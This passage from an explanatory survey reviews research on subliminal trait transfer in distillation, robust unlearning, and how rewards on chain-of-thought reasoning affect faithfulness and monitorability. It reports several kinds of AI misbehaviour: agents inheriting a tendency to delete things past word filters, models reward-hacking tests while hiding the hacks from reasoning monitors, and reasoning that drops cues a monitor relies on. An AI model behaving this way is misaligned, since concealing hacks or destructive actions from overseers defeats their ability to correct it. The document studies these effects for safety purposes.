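If this explanation is right, a developer can limit the transfer by penalizing the student during training whenever it moves too far in the trait's direction. Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen. Malicious answers fell from 29.5% to 6.4% and owl answers from 30.7% to 1.7%. Qwen lost almost no accuracy on the number task, though Llama lost about four percentage points. The method requires measuring the trait's direction, so it can protect only against traits the developer already suspects.

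### An agent that deletes things

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a tendency to destroy things can spread between agents that use software tools, the same way a harmless preference for an animal spreads between models.

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something, such as a file containing exploit code. This model served as the teacher and wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as listing records. They threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including forms of "delete", "remove" and "clean". They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

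The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The agent could use four destructive tools or ten others, including ones that archive the file or flag it for review. Dang and colleagues also trained two control students. The random control's teacher had learned random harmless tasks. The format-matched control's teacher had learned the same 150 tasks as the deletion teacher, but with a reversible tool in place of each destructive one.

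In the first version of the test, the agent only wrote a plan. In the second, it carried out its actions on simulated files and accounts over up to eight turns.

| Agent | Destructive action first, plan only | Destructive action first, carried out | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
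| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The random control's 16.4% suggests that part of the plan-only effect does not come from a preference for deletion. The teachers wrote plans of about ten words, usually with a single action, while the untrained model wrote about 65 words with three or four actions. A student that copies the short style commits to an action immediately, and sometimes that action is destructive. In the second version, where agents could look up information before acting, both controls chose a destructive action first almost as rarely as the untrained model. The deletion teacher's student still did so about five times as often as the controls.

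The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 35.5% is an average of three training runs, with rates of 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%. The lowest rate is barely above the format-matched control's average and is below the random control's. The evidence that an effect exists is stronger. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters averaged 33.1% and 22.8%, compared with 3.8% and 6.6% for their untrained baselines, and every run was above its baseline.

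### What the filter missed

It is not clear what carried the tendency. Dang and colleagues had another language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction, and it found one plan that the word filter had missed. Retraining without that plan did not help, and the average rate was 41.8%. The visible actions in the remaining plans were, if anything, milder than those in the format-matched control's data, so a student that only copied them should have become more cautious.

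The filter may have passed some information to the student. It removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the deletion teacher's plans in the three runs, but at most three of the 400 plans from either control teacher. The student therefore trained mainly on jobs for which its teacher had not planned any deletions. In most conditions, students trained on fewer surviving plans were more destructive, but this could also be because the filter removes more plans from more destructive teachers. The larger models still passed on the tendency even though most of their plans survived the filter, so heavy filtering is not necessary for the effect.

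When the instructions ruled out destruction, as for an account under a legal hold, students rarely destroyed anything. The rate was 3% or less in nearly every test. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to prefer destruction only when the task contained a trigger phrase. Its students did not pick up that preference, possibly because this teacher had learned it less thoroughly.

Transfer to a different model family was weaker. Qwen students of the Llama teacher chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of plans, compared with 16.2% for untrained Qwen. One of the three Qwen students was well below that baseline, at 3.6%. Qwen had no format-matched control, so some of the nine-point increase may come from the short style of the plans.

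### A cautious teacher

If hidden traits can spread from teacher to student, a careful teacher might make its students safer without anyone writing examples of caution. Dang and colleagues studied a teacher that preferred reversible actions. On 20 tasks where deletion was the correct response, such as handling an account that belonged to a verified botnet, its student chose a reversible action instead in 82.7% of attempts, compared with 1.0% for the untrained model.

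The student's caution may be ordinary imitation, because the filter removed only destructive language and the training plans could still openly show the teacher archiving and suspending things. The caution was also misplaced, because policy required the student to remove the botnet account. The benefit may not extend to ambiguous tasks either. The same teacher seems to have trained the format-matched control, and on those tasks the control's plans began with a destructive action more often than the untrained model's did.

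### A skill that stays behind

Developers sometimes want to remove a capability from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The usual methods, known as unlearning, train the model to do badly on that subject. The capability then appears to be gone, but fine-tuning the model on a little of the forbidden material quickly restores it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that this can happen even if a model's outputs reveal nothing. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean as the capability to remove, and a second model on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model, and the other started with random weights.

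Both students came to match the English-only model almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the student with the random start, which was about as slow as the English-only model. The two students had learned from the same teacher and behaved almost identically, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic, where they aimed to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division.

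In practice, a developer rarely has a model that never learned the unwanted skill. Lee and colleagues therefore used the bilingual model as the teacher instead, after applying ordinary unlearning to it. One of their methods, MaxEnt, trains the model to assign equal probability to every token when given Korean text. The suppressed model still relearned Korean quickly. A student trained from random weights to copy its outputs relearned it more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

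The student's quality is limited by how well unlearning suppresses the unwanted skills in its teacher. In arithmetic, a different unlearning method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. The student distilled from this teacher was also less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt student, though more resistant than its own teacher.

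Distillation is therefore a cheap safety measure for a company that already plans to train a small model from scratch on a large one's outputs, because it only has to run the unlearning step first. In these experiments, that step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. A company that wants to keep its existing model would have to retrain it from random weights, which is very expensive.

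### Damaging the network only partly

Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO, begins with the suppressed model and damages its weights instead of replacing them:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, β sets how strong the noise is, and α sets how much of the old network to give up. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give

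0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212

Most of the change here comes from shrinking the old weight, and the noise adds little; α also mattered much more than β in the experiments. The damaged network then trains on the outputs of the undamaged suppressed model until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the skills to keep or has gone through the pretraining data once.

A larger α slows relearning, but repairing the model then takes more compute. For Korean, even an α of 0.2 gave some protection, and the benefit grew fairly steadily with compute. For multiplication and division, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute.

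That is still a lot of compute. The figure comes from small models that Lee and colleagues trained, including a language model with 100 million parameters. They measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute the teacher used to produce outputs.

UNDO worked less well on the more realistic problem of removing dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. It slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did not train the damaged model for long enough, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. If they are right, fully repairing a large model would take far more training than they did. UNDO also removes only the capabilities a developer thinks to suppress,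 and anyone with enough relevant training data can still teach them to the model again.

### How much the starting network explains

The starting network is one possible explanation for both findings. The students in the owl experiment began as copies of the teacher's original model and acquired the teacher's trait, whereas Lee and colleagues' students began from random weights and did not acquire the hidden skill.

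Liu and colleagues' comparison of model families supports the first half of this claim. Qwen students gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time after training on numbers from a malicious Qwen teacher, but less than 1% of the time when the teacher was a Llama or Gemma model. The researchers had even selected the examples with the largest preference gaps for each student, which should have favoured transfer.

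However, the two lines of research involve different processes. An owl student starts without the trait and gets it from the teacher. The bilingual student relearned Korean quickly because it had kept its own knowledge of the language; its teacher had never known any. So a shared starting point can help a teacher's trait reach a student, and a student that starts with a skill can keep it, but evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

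The teachers also differ in how much information their outputs carry. The owl instruction slightly changes which numbers a teacher writes, so those numbers contain a signal. MaxEnt is meant to make the suppressed model's outputs on Korean carry no information. Perhaps the students with random weights failed to learn Korean mainly because there was so little left to copy. Learning Korean also takes far more information than learning a favourite animal.

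Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest another reason. They used snapshots of a small model, Pythia-160M, from different points in its pretraining as teachers and students, and trained the students on the teachers' full output probabilities. A teacher made from the 2,000-step snapshot could pass a preference for bears to later snapshots, but a student made from the 2,000-step snapshot acquired almost nothing, even from later teachers with stronger preferences. A network with random weights may therefore be unable to pick up subtle signals at first, whichever teacher it has. However, Lee and colleagues' students trained for much longer and could have gained this ability during training.

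### Transfer without a shared start

Some researchers have concluded that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, call this a strict prerequisite in digit-recognition networks like the one with spare outputs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the same is true of language models, because the student must share the structures that turned the teacher's bias into a pattern of numbers.

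Tang and colleagues' main result contradicts this for language models. They repeated the number experiment with many pairs of models from the Pythia and OLMo families. The table shows the share of students that favoured the target animal more than every control student did, and how much the preference typically increased among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
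|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same random weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different random weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 points |
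| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row has significantly more successful transfers than chance would produce. The same-model rows have by far the largest effects, and only they meet the theorem's condition, because two models that begin pretraining from the same random weights are different networks by the time fine-tuning starts. The results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees some transfer in a small step from a shared start but does not rule out transfer between other pairs. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to need long training that made the student worse at language, so they may overstate the risk in normal use.

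The advantage of starting from the same model as the teacher disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full output probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. Tang and colleagues tested this using on-policy distillation on ordinary text that never mentioned the target animal. The preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage.

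This kind of transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher assigns a probability to the word "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, and nearly eliminated it between the small Pythia model and a larger one. A filter that checks only the text would miss this signal.

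Dang and colleagues' results don't fit a strict requirement of identical weights either. Their Llama models have three and eight billion parameters, so their weights cannot be identical, yet the destructive tendency passed in both directions, with increases of 13.0 and 14.8 points over the untrained models. Some of each increase may again be due to the short plans.

A cleaner test of the starting network's role would use two different English-only models, A and B. A researcher would teach Korean to a copy of A, suppress that ability, and distil the copy into the original A and into B. If the distillation sped up A's learning of Korean more than B's, then sharing a starting network would have let a hidden skill pass to the student, as well as a preference.

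Kitkana and Arora note that engineers often start a student from weights derived from the teacher because this makes distillation work better. It also makes the student more likely to inherit the teacher's unwanted traits. Starting from a different pretrained model avoids much of that risk and takes less training than starting from random weights. But it does not help remove a dangerous capability if the other model also learned it in pretraining.

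## Rewards on a language model's written reasoning

A developer who cannot find an unwanted trait in the training data may still catch its effects later by reading the model's chain of thought.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model's written reasoning can reveal what the model is about to do. First, in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text, which works as the model's memory. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Neither reason guarantees that the text mentions everything relevant.

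Developers also have reasons to reward the reasoning itself. Rewarding each correct step gives the model more information than rewarding only the final answer, much as shaping does for a robot. Rewarding short reasoning makes the model cheaper to run. Both kinds of reward change the text that people rely on to oversee the model.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where GPT-5.2's reasoning failed to do this. The model had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An observer who relied on the stated principle would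 have predicted that it would stay on course again.

To measure faithfulness, Mayne and colleagues ask other models to predict such answers, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it adds 9 of the 30 points still available, so the score is 30%. Explanations from 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

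Monitorability is whether a reader can detect a particular fact about the model's behaviour from its reasoning, such as that a user's hint changed the answer. A model can do well on this measure and badly on the other if it mentions the hint but answers so erratically that nobody can predict it. The reverse can happen if it describes its usual criteria accurately but leaves out the hint.

### Rewarding each step

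The best-known case for rewarding steps is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It compared outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final answer, with process supervision, which gives feedback on every step. One problem in the paper leads to the equation 5x = 2(3x − 7), and the answer is 14. If a model wrongly expands the right-hand side to 6x − 7, it gets 7. The model learns only that 7 is wrong under outcome supervision, but process supervision also shows which line has the mistake.

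Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues then trained a reward model, built on GPT-4, to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and if one drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.13.

To test the reward model, the researchers had a second model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This method solved 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems. On 234 questions from recent maths and science exams, process supervision answered 72.9% correctly, compared with 63.8% for outcome supervision and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

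They also reduced the need for human labels by choosing to label solutions that were wrong but that the current reward model rated highly. In a smaller experiment, where a large reward model supplied the labels instead of people, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Process supervision performed better, so they describe its alignment tax as negative.

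The evidence for better performance is strong, but the experiments did not measure safety. They used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions, which did not change how the generator writes. Training the generator with the reward model through RL would reinforce whatever kind of text scores well, and that could include steps that look correct but have little to do with how the generator reached its answer.

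### Penalising suspicious reasoning

The same problem is worse when the reward depends on whether the reasoning looks well-intentioned. A labeller can check an algebraic step, but has no similar way to check whether a model has written down its real plan.

Later experiments have mostly looked at reward hacking, earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model might write a program that gives the right output for the visible tests and fails on everything else. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pass visible tests while avoiding detection by a monitor that read its reasoning. The version they selected for its high level of concealment hacked 86.3% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. Because of how they selected it, this result shows what can happen rather than what is typical.

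Google DeepMind saw a milder form of this in a small training run that was not part of any released model, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. While training acted on the reasoning, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, but the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where training did not act on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

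A likely reason is that a model can avoid such a penalty if it stops hacking or just stops writing about the hack, but only the second lets it keep the reward for passing the tests.

Reasoning can also become uninformative even when it isn't rewarded. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with faulty rewards on the output only. One of the rewards favored code that passed some tests and failed others. The trained models hacked their rewards 87% of the time on average, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. In another task, some answers were three times as long as the prompt allowed, even though the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit.

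*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models rewarded only for correct answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that such training can improve monitorability, but only with suitable data, and that better problem-solving does not imply more transparent reasoning.

Some rewards on content do make reasoning more useful to a monitor. Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning z that makes the model's own output o more predictable:

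[log p(o | z) − log(average of p(o | z′))] / length of o

The average is over all the chains of thought z′ the model wrote for the same prompt. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the top line equals ln 4, or about 1.39. This reward doesn't depend on whether the plan is good, so the model gains nothing by leaving out a bad plan. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from given reasoning, since it could otherwise develop a private code. After this training, the model that had avoided the monitor hacked 26.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those hacks with few false alarms.

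### Three rewards for short reasoning

A reward for brevity saves tokens every time someone uses the model, but it does not reduce the number of examples the model needs to learn a skill. It also usually requires an extra round of RL.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three such rewards. In the formulas below, c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and n is the length of the response in tokens.

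- ThinkPrune cuts every response off at L tokens and then gives a reward of c. A response that hasn't reached its answer by then earns nothing.
- L1 states a target length b in the prompt and gives c − α·|b − n|, so it penalises responses that are too short as well as those that are too long.
- GLP, short for group length penalty, compares several responses to the same problem. It first calculates λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min), where n_min and n_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct response earns 1 + β·λ. A wrong one earns β·λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise, so it can lose reward for being long but never gains any for being short.

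Suppose a model writes three correct responses to one problem. With L at 2,500, b at 1,000, α at 0.0003 and β at 1, the rewards are:

| Length in tokens | ThinkPrune | L1 | GLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

ThinkPrune does not reward shortening a response further once it fits the limit. GLP compares responses only with each other, so it keeps rewarding shorter reasoning no matter how short the reasoning already is.

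Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with each method on 2,223 competition maths problems. They tested the L1 models with target lengths of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, so there were five settings for each model and 15 in all.

### Less predictable answers

They measured faithfulness with Mayne and colleagues' score on seven decision tasks, such as predicting from a description whether a patient has diabetes.

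| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| GLP | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The clearest exception was GLP on Qwen3-8B, which shortened the reasoning by 65% and raised faithfulness from 29.8% to 33.1%. On Qwen3-4B, the same method shortened the reasoning by 75% and lowered faithfulness by almost ten points.

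Many of the trained models answered less consistently when they saw the same question several times, and this explains the results better than length alone. If a model gives its most common answer only 60% of the time, no explanation can help an observer predict its answer more than 60% of the time. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and 0.46 with the change in length. Length alone also fails to explain why the most generous L1 target gave the lowest faithfulness on two of the three models.

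Some of that first correlation comes from the measure itself, because lower consistency reduces the highest score an explanation can earn. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated that this lower maximum accounted for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell, but only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with the two shorter L1 targets.

The diabetes task shows how this happens. The original Olmo3-7B model relied mostly on glucose. It predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for patients with diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal levels. Its reasoning still presented a prediabetic glucose level as the main risk, but its answers no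 longer followed it reliably. Faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

This is a safety problem in deployment even if nobody reads the reasoning, because a patient who asks again could get a different answer. But the effect varied between tasks. On a bank marketing task, L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised its faithfulness by around 20 points.

Length training also made the reasoning less informative in cases where a small change to a patient's details changed the model's answer. Before the training, reading the reasoning already made the observers' predictions slightly worse in these cases. In 10 of the 15 settings, the training made their predictions another three to eight points worse.

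### What a monitor could still detect

To measure monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue to the prompt and checked whether it changed the answer. Another model then read only the reasoning and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. In one test, the cue revealed what the user wanted to hear. In the other, the cue was a misleading sentence in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain wrong answer.

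The score has to allow for the fact that a model sometimes gives the suggested answer without being influenced by the cue. It is

min(1, f / R) × √(t₀ · t₁)

where f is the share of suggested answers that the monitor flags and R is the share that the cue accounts for. The last two terms measure how well the monitor avoids false alarms: t₀ is the share of responses it leaves unflagged when there is no cue, and t₁ is the same share when there is a cue but the model gives a different answer.

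Suppose a cue raises the frequency of the suggested answer from 20% to 50%. The cue then accounts for 30 of those 50 points, so R is 0.6. If the monitor flags 45% of the suggested answers and both t₀ and t₁ are 0.9, the score is (0.45 / 0.6) × 0.9, or about 0.68.

In the test with users' preferences, no model's score fell by more than 0.08 after training, although some wrote 70% less. Even the shortest reasoning tended to begin with a summary of the user and relate the answer to the user's views.

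On the medical questions, scores fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but L1 with the 512-token target lowered them by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. Compression relative to the original model predicted these losses better than final length did. For example, Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

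The cue's influence became hard to see in two ways. With the shortest target, Qwen3-8B often left the cue out of its reasoning. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of responses, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the colleagues' opinion but presented it as confirming a medical argument, which gives a monitor little reason for suspicion.

The score also doesn't measure how strongly a cue affects the model. After GLP training, a misleading sentence about the most frequent diagnosis raised Olmo3-7B's rate of choosing the suggested answer by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 before training. When a cue influences more answers, a monitor may catch the same proportion of them and still miss more in total.

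### When a length reward conflicts with the task

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) made a more pessimistic prediction in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, based on how a reward on the reasoning relates to the reward on the output. According to Yan and Hewitt's summary of the finding, reasoning can become obfuscated when the two rewards conflict.

Suppose a faulty output reward rewards a coding model for hacking its tests. A reward for describing the planned code accurately would be aligned with the output reward, because the model can earn both by hacking the tests and describing the hack. A reward for British spelling would be orthogonal, because it is unrelated to the hack. A penalty for mentioning the hack would be in conflict, because the model would lose reward for writing down the plan that earns the output reward. The hidden hacks in the experiments with monitors fit this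 rule. Yan and Hewitt's own results show that the rule can't explain every loss of monitorability, because their models became less monitorable without any reward on their reasoning.

According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks with a penalty on reasoning longer than a fixed limit.

A length penalty could conflict with a task. Suppose a problem takes eight steps, a correct answer earns 1, and each written step after the third reduces the reward by 0.1. A model that writes all eight steps and answers correctly earns 0.5. If it can do the last five without writing them and still be right 90% of the time, it earns 0.9 on average, so training favours leaving them out. A model that is right only 40% of the time without writing them earns 0.4 on average, so it does better by writing them. There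 is no conflict if the original reasoning was mostly repetition, because the model can cut the repetition without losing anything a monitor needs.

This may be why the two studies differ. Lewis-Lim and colleagues started with models that wrote a great deal, and their monitor only had to find a mention of the cue, which can fit in one sentence. They trained the models on ordinary maths problems, so training did not specifically reward omitting cues. The medical results with the shortest target agree with Kaufmann and colleagues' prediction, because the model probably had to leave out important information to be that brief. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to hack their reward while reasoning in Chinese.

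Anwar and colleagues found a more general loss of monitorability with a fourth length reward, which penalised long responses only when the model solved a problem in all eight attempts. Training GPT-OSS-120B this way cut its median reasoning on a set of hard science questions from 681 tokens to 230. An AI judge rated how completely and clearly the reasoning explained the answer, and the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. This test is stricter than looking for one cue, because every missing step can lower the rating. Accuracy also fell, from 50.4% to 44.3% on the science questions and from 77.9% to 58.8% on competition maths, so the shorter reasoning probably left out steps that the model needed. Further training with their reward for informative reasoning recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens.

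A length penalty could do more harm in stronger models, because they can leave more steps unwritten and still get the right answer. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that better pretraining improves reasoning without a chain of thought, and that RL can increase a model's control over what it writes. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models with only four to eight billion parameters. They also wanted to test agents on long tasks with hidden objectives, but in early trials even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete those tasks reliably enough to evaluate.

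## Can a rule predict whether a faster method will be safer?

Most of the methods in the eight cases can make a system safer or less safe, depending on how people use them. The table gives the main result for each case and what changed it.

| Method | What it saved | Safety measured | Direction | What changed the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot skills learned from recordings | Robot trials | Violations in training | Mixed | Unsafe examples in the data, or a check for unfamiliar situations |
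| A longer length-scale in controller tuning | Trials | Unsafe trials during tuning | No change or less safe | Whether performance really varies that slowly |
| Distance-based reward shaping | Trials | Deaths in training | Less safe | In another task, a penalty for going near obstacles |
| Half an hour of human driving, added to self-play | Human driving data | Collisions and road departures in simulated use | Fewer at-fault collisions, more departures | The amount of data, and whether other traffic reacts |
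| Web-trained models for robots | Probably demonstrations | Hazardous instructions carried out | Unsafe, but with no baseline | Recorded refusals among the demonstrations |
| Distillation on harmless instructions | Training examples | Attack success rate in use | Less safe | Whether teacher and student both used the chat format |
| Distillation from a teacher with a hidden trait or a suppressed skill | Computation | Destructive actions, relearning of the skill | Less safe for traits, safer for skills | The student's starting network |
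| Rewards for short reasoning | Generated tokens | Oversight | Mostly worse | How much the model had to leave out |

A useful rule would predict whether a faster method makes an agent safer or less safe. In the tests below, a rule scores a hit if it predicts the direction correctly, a miss if it gets it wrong, and a split if the results went both ways. The web-trained robots have no baseline, so that test checks only whether they behaved as a rule predicts.

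### Fewer trials mean fewer accidents

The rule is that if a method lets an agent reach the same skill in fewer trials, the agent has fewer safety violations while learning. It applies only where the method saves trials and violations can happen during them. The cases that meet both conditions are robot skills, controller tuning and reward shaping.

On the lava grid with the smaller view, Khabibullaev and Dandekar's shortest-path reward raised the early death rate from 18.7% to 43.0%. At those rates, the shaped agent would have to learn the task in under 43% as many trips as the unshaped agent to have fewer deaths in total. Since deaths are concentrated early in training, it probably doesn't have fewer, so shaping counts as a miss for the rule. Controller tuning is also a miss, because a longer length-scale at best leaves violations at zero and at worst allows unsafe trials. The robot skill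 prior had mixed results, with fewer violations on three tasks and more on three others, so the rule has no clear hits.

When a method helps an agent learn both faster and more safely, the safety may be causing the speed. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) added a "safety layer" to a standard RL algorithm. The layer corrects any action that would break a constraint before the agent carries it out. The agent broke no constraints and learned much faster. In these tasks, crossing a boundary ended the run, so agents without the layer kept losing their chance to find the reward.

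A strict safety limit can also make learning much slower. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied an agent that has to earn close to the best possible reward while keeping its average safety cost under a limit. At the start, it does not know what its actions lead to. If its final policy may exceed the limit by a small amount, it needs about as many samples as an agent with no limit. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number of samples grows in proportion to

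S·A·H⁵ / (ε²·ζ²)

Here S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, H is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, and ε is how far the policy may fall short of the best reward. The Slater constant, ζ, is how far inside the limit the safest possible policy stays. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the hardest cases.

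Without the strict limit, the number of samples needed is S·A·H³/ε², so strict safety multiplies it by (H/ζ)². If H is 100, the agent needs about 100 times as many samples when ζ is 10 and about 10,000 times as many when ζ is 1. To be sure of staying within the limit, the agent has to aim slightly inside it. When there is little room, even a small margin can greatly reduce reward, so the agent has to use a tiny margin and measure very precisely how close it is to the limit. For agents that learn from recorded data, *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that if no policy has any room to spare, no method can ensure zero violations.

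Vaswani and colleagues assumed a simulator that can sample any action in any situation. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves an upper bound of the same form for an agent that has to learn by acting. In both papers, "zero violation" means that the final policy's average cost is within the limit, so individual accidents can still happen.

These bounds apply to a learner with no prior knowledge of its environment. A learner with a good prior can beat them because it starts with information it would otherwise need trials to collect. Safety then depends on whether that information is right.

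### The learner takes on its source's habits

In five cases, the agent learns from a source, which may be a demonstrator, a teacher model or the text used in pretraining. The rule is that the agent acts safely in exactly the situations where its source did.

The rule correctly predicts the result for hidden traits. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, students of the deletion teacher became more destructive. The rule is also mostly right about the human driving data. The policy caused fewer collisions but left the road more often, and those departures resembled errors in the converted human recordings. However, the policy did not inherit its anchor's general clumsiness.

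The rule is wrong about web-trained robots, which finished hazardous tasks nearly as often as safe ones even though the web is full of warnings. It is also wrong about lost refusals, because students became less safe even when their teacher refused almost every harmful request. It is partly right about the skill prior, which learned only from safe steps but raised violations on some tasks. Across the five cases, the rule is right about two, wrong about two and partly right about one.

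Whether a habit spreads can also depend on how the student learns from the teacher. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used a Gemma teacher that refused every request containing a hidden trigger. It tested four methods, in which students learned from either the teacher's text or its probabilities, on either lists of numbers or ordinary instructions. Learning from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary instructions raised one student's refusals of triggered requests from 1.5% to 85.5%, and a smaller student's from 1.5% to 56.5%. With the other three methods, refusals stayed between 0% and 2.5%. The teacher had the same habit every time, so the rule would have been right for only one of the four methods.

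The rule is also hard to apply when an agent learns from several sources. A web-trained robot learns from the web and then from demonstrations, and a student chat model learns from its teacher but also has its own earlier safety training. Amending the rule to use only the most recent source wouldn't reliably solve this, because that source often contains no hazards from which the agent could learn a safe or unsafe habit.

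### Harm appears where the source contains no hazards

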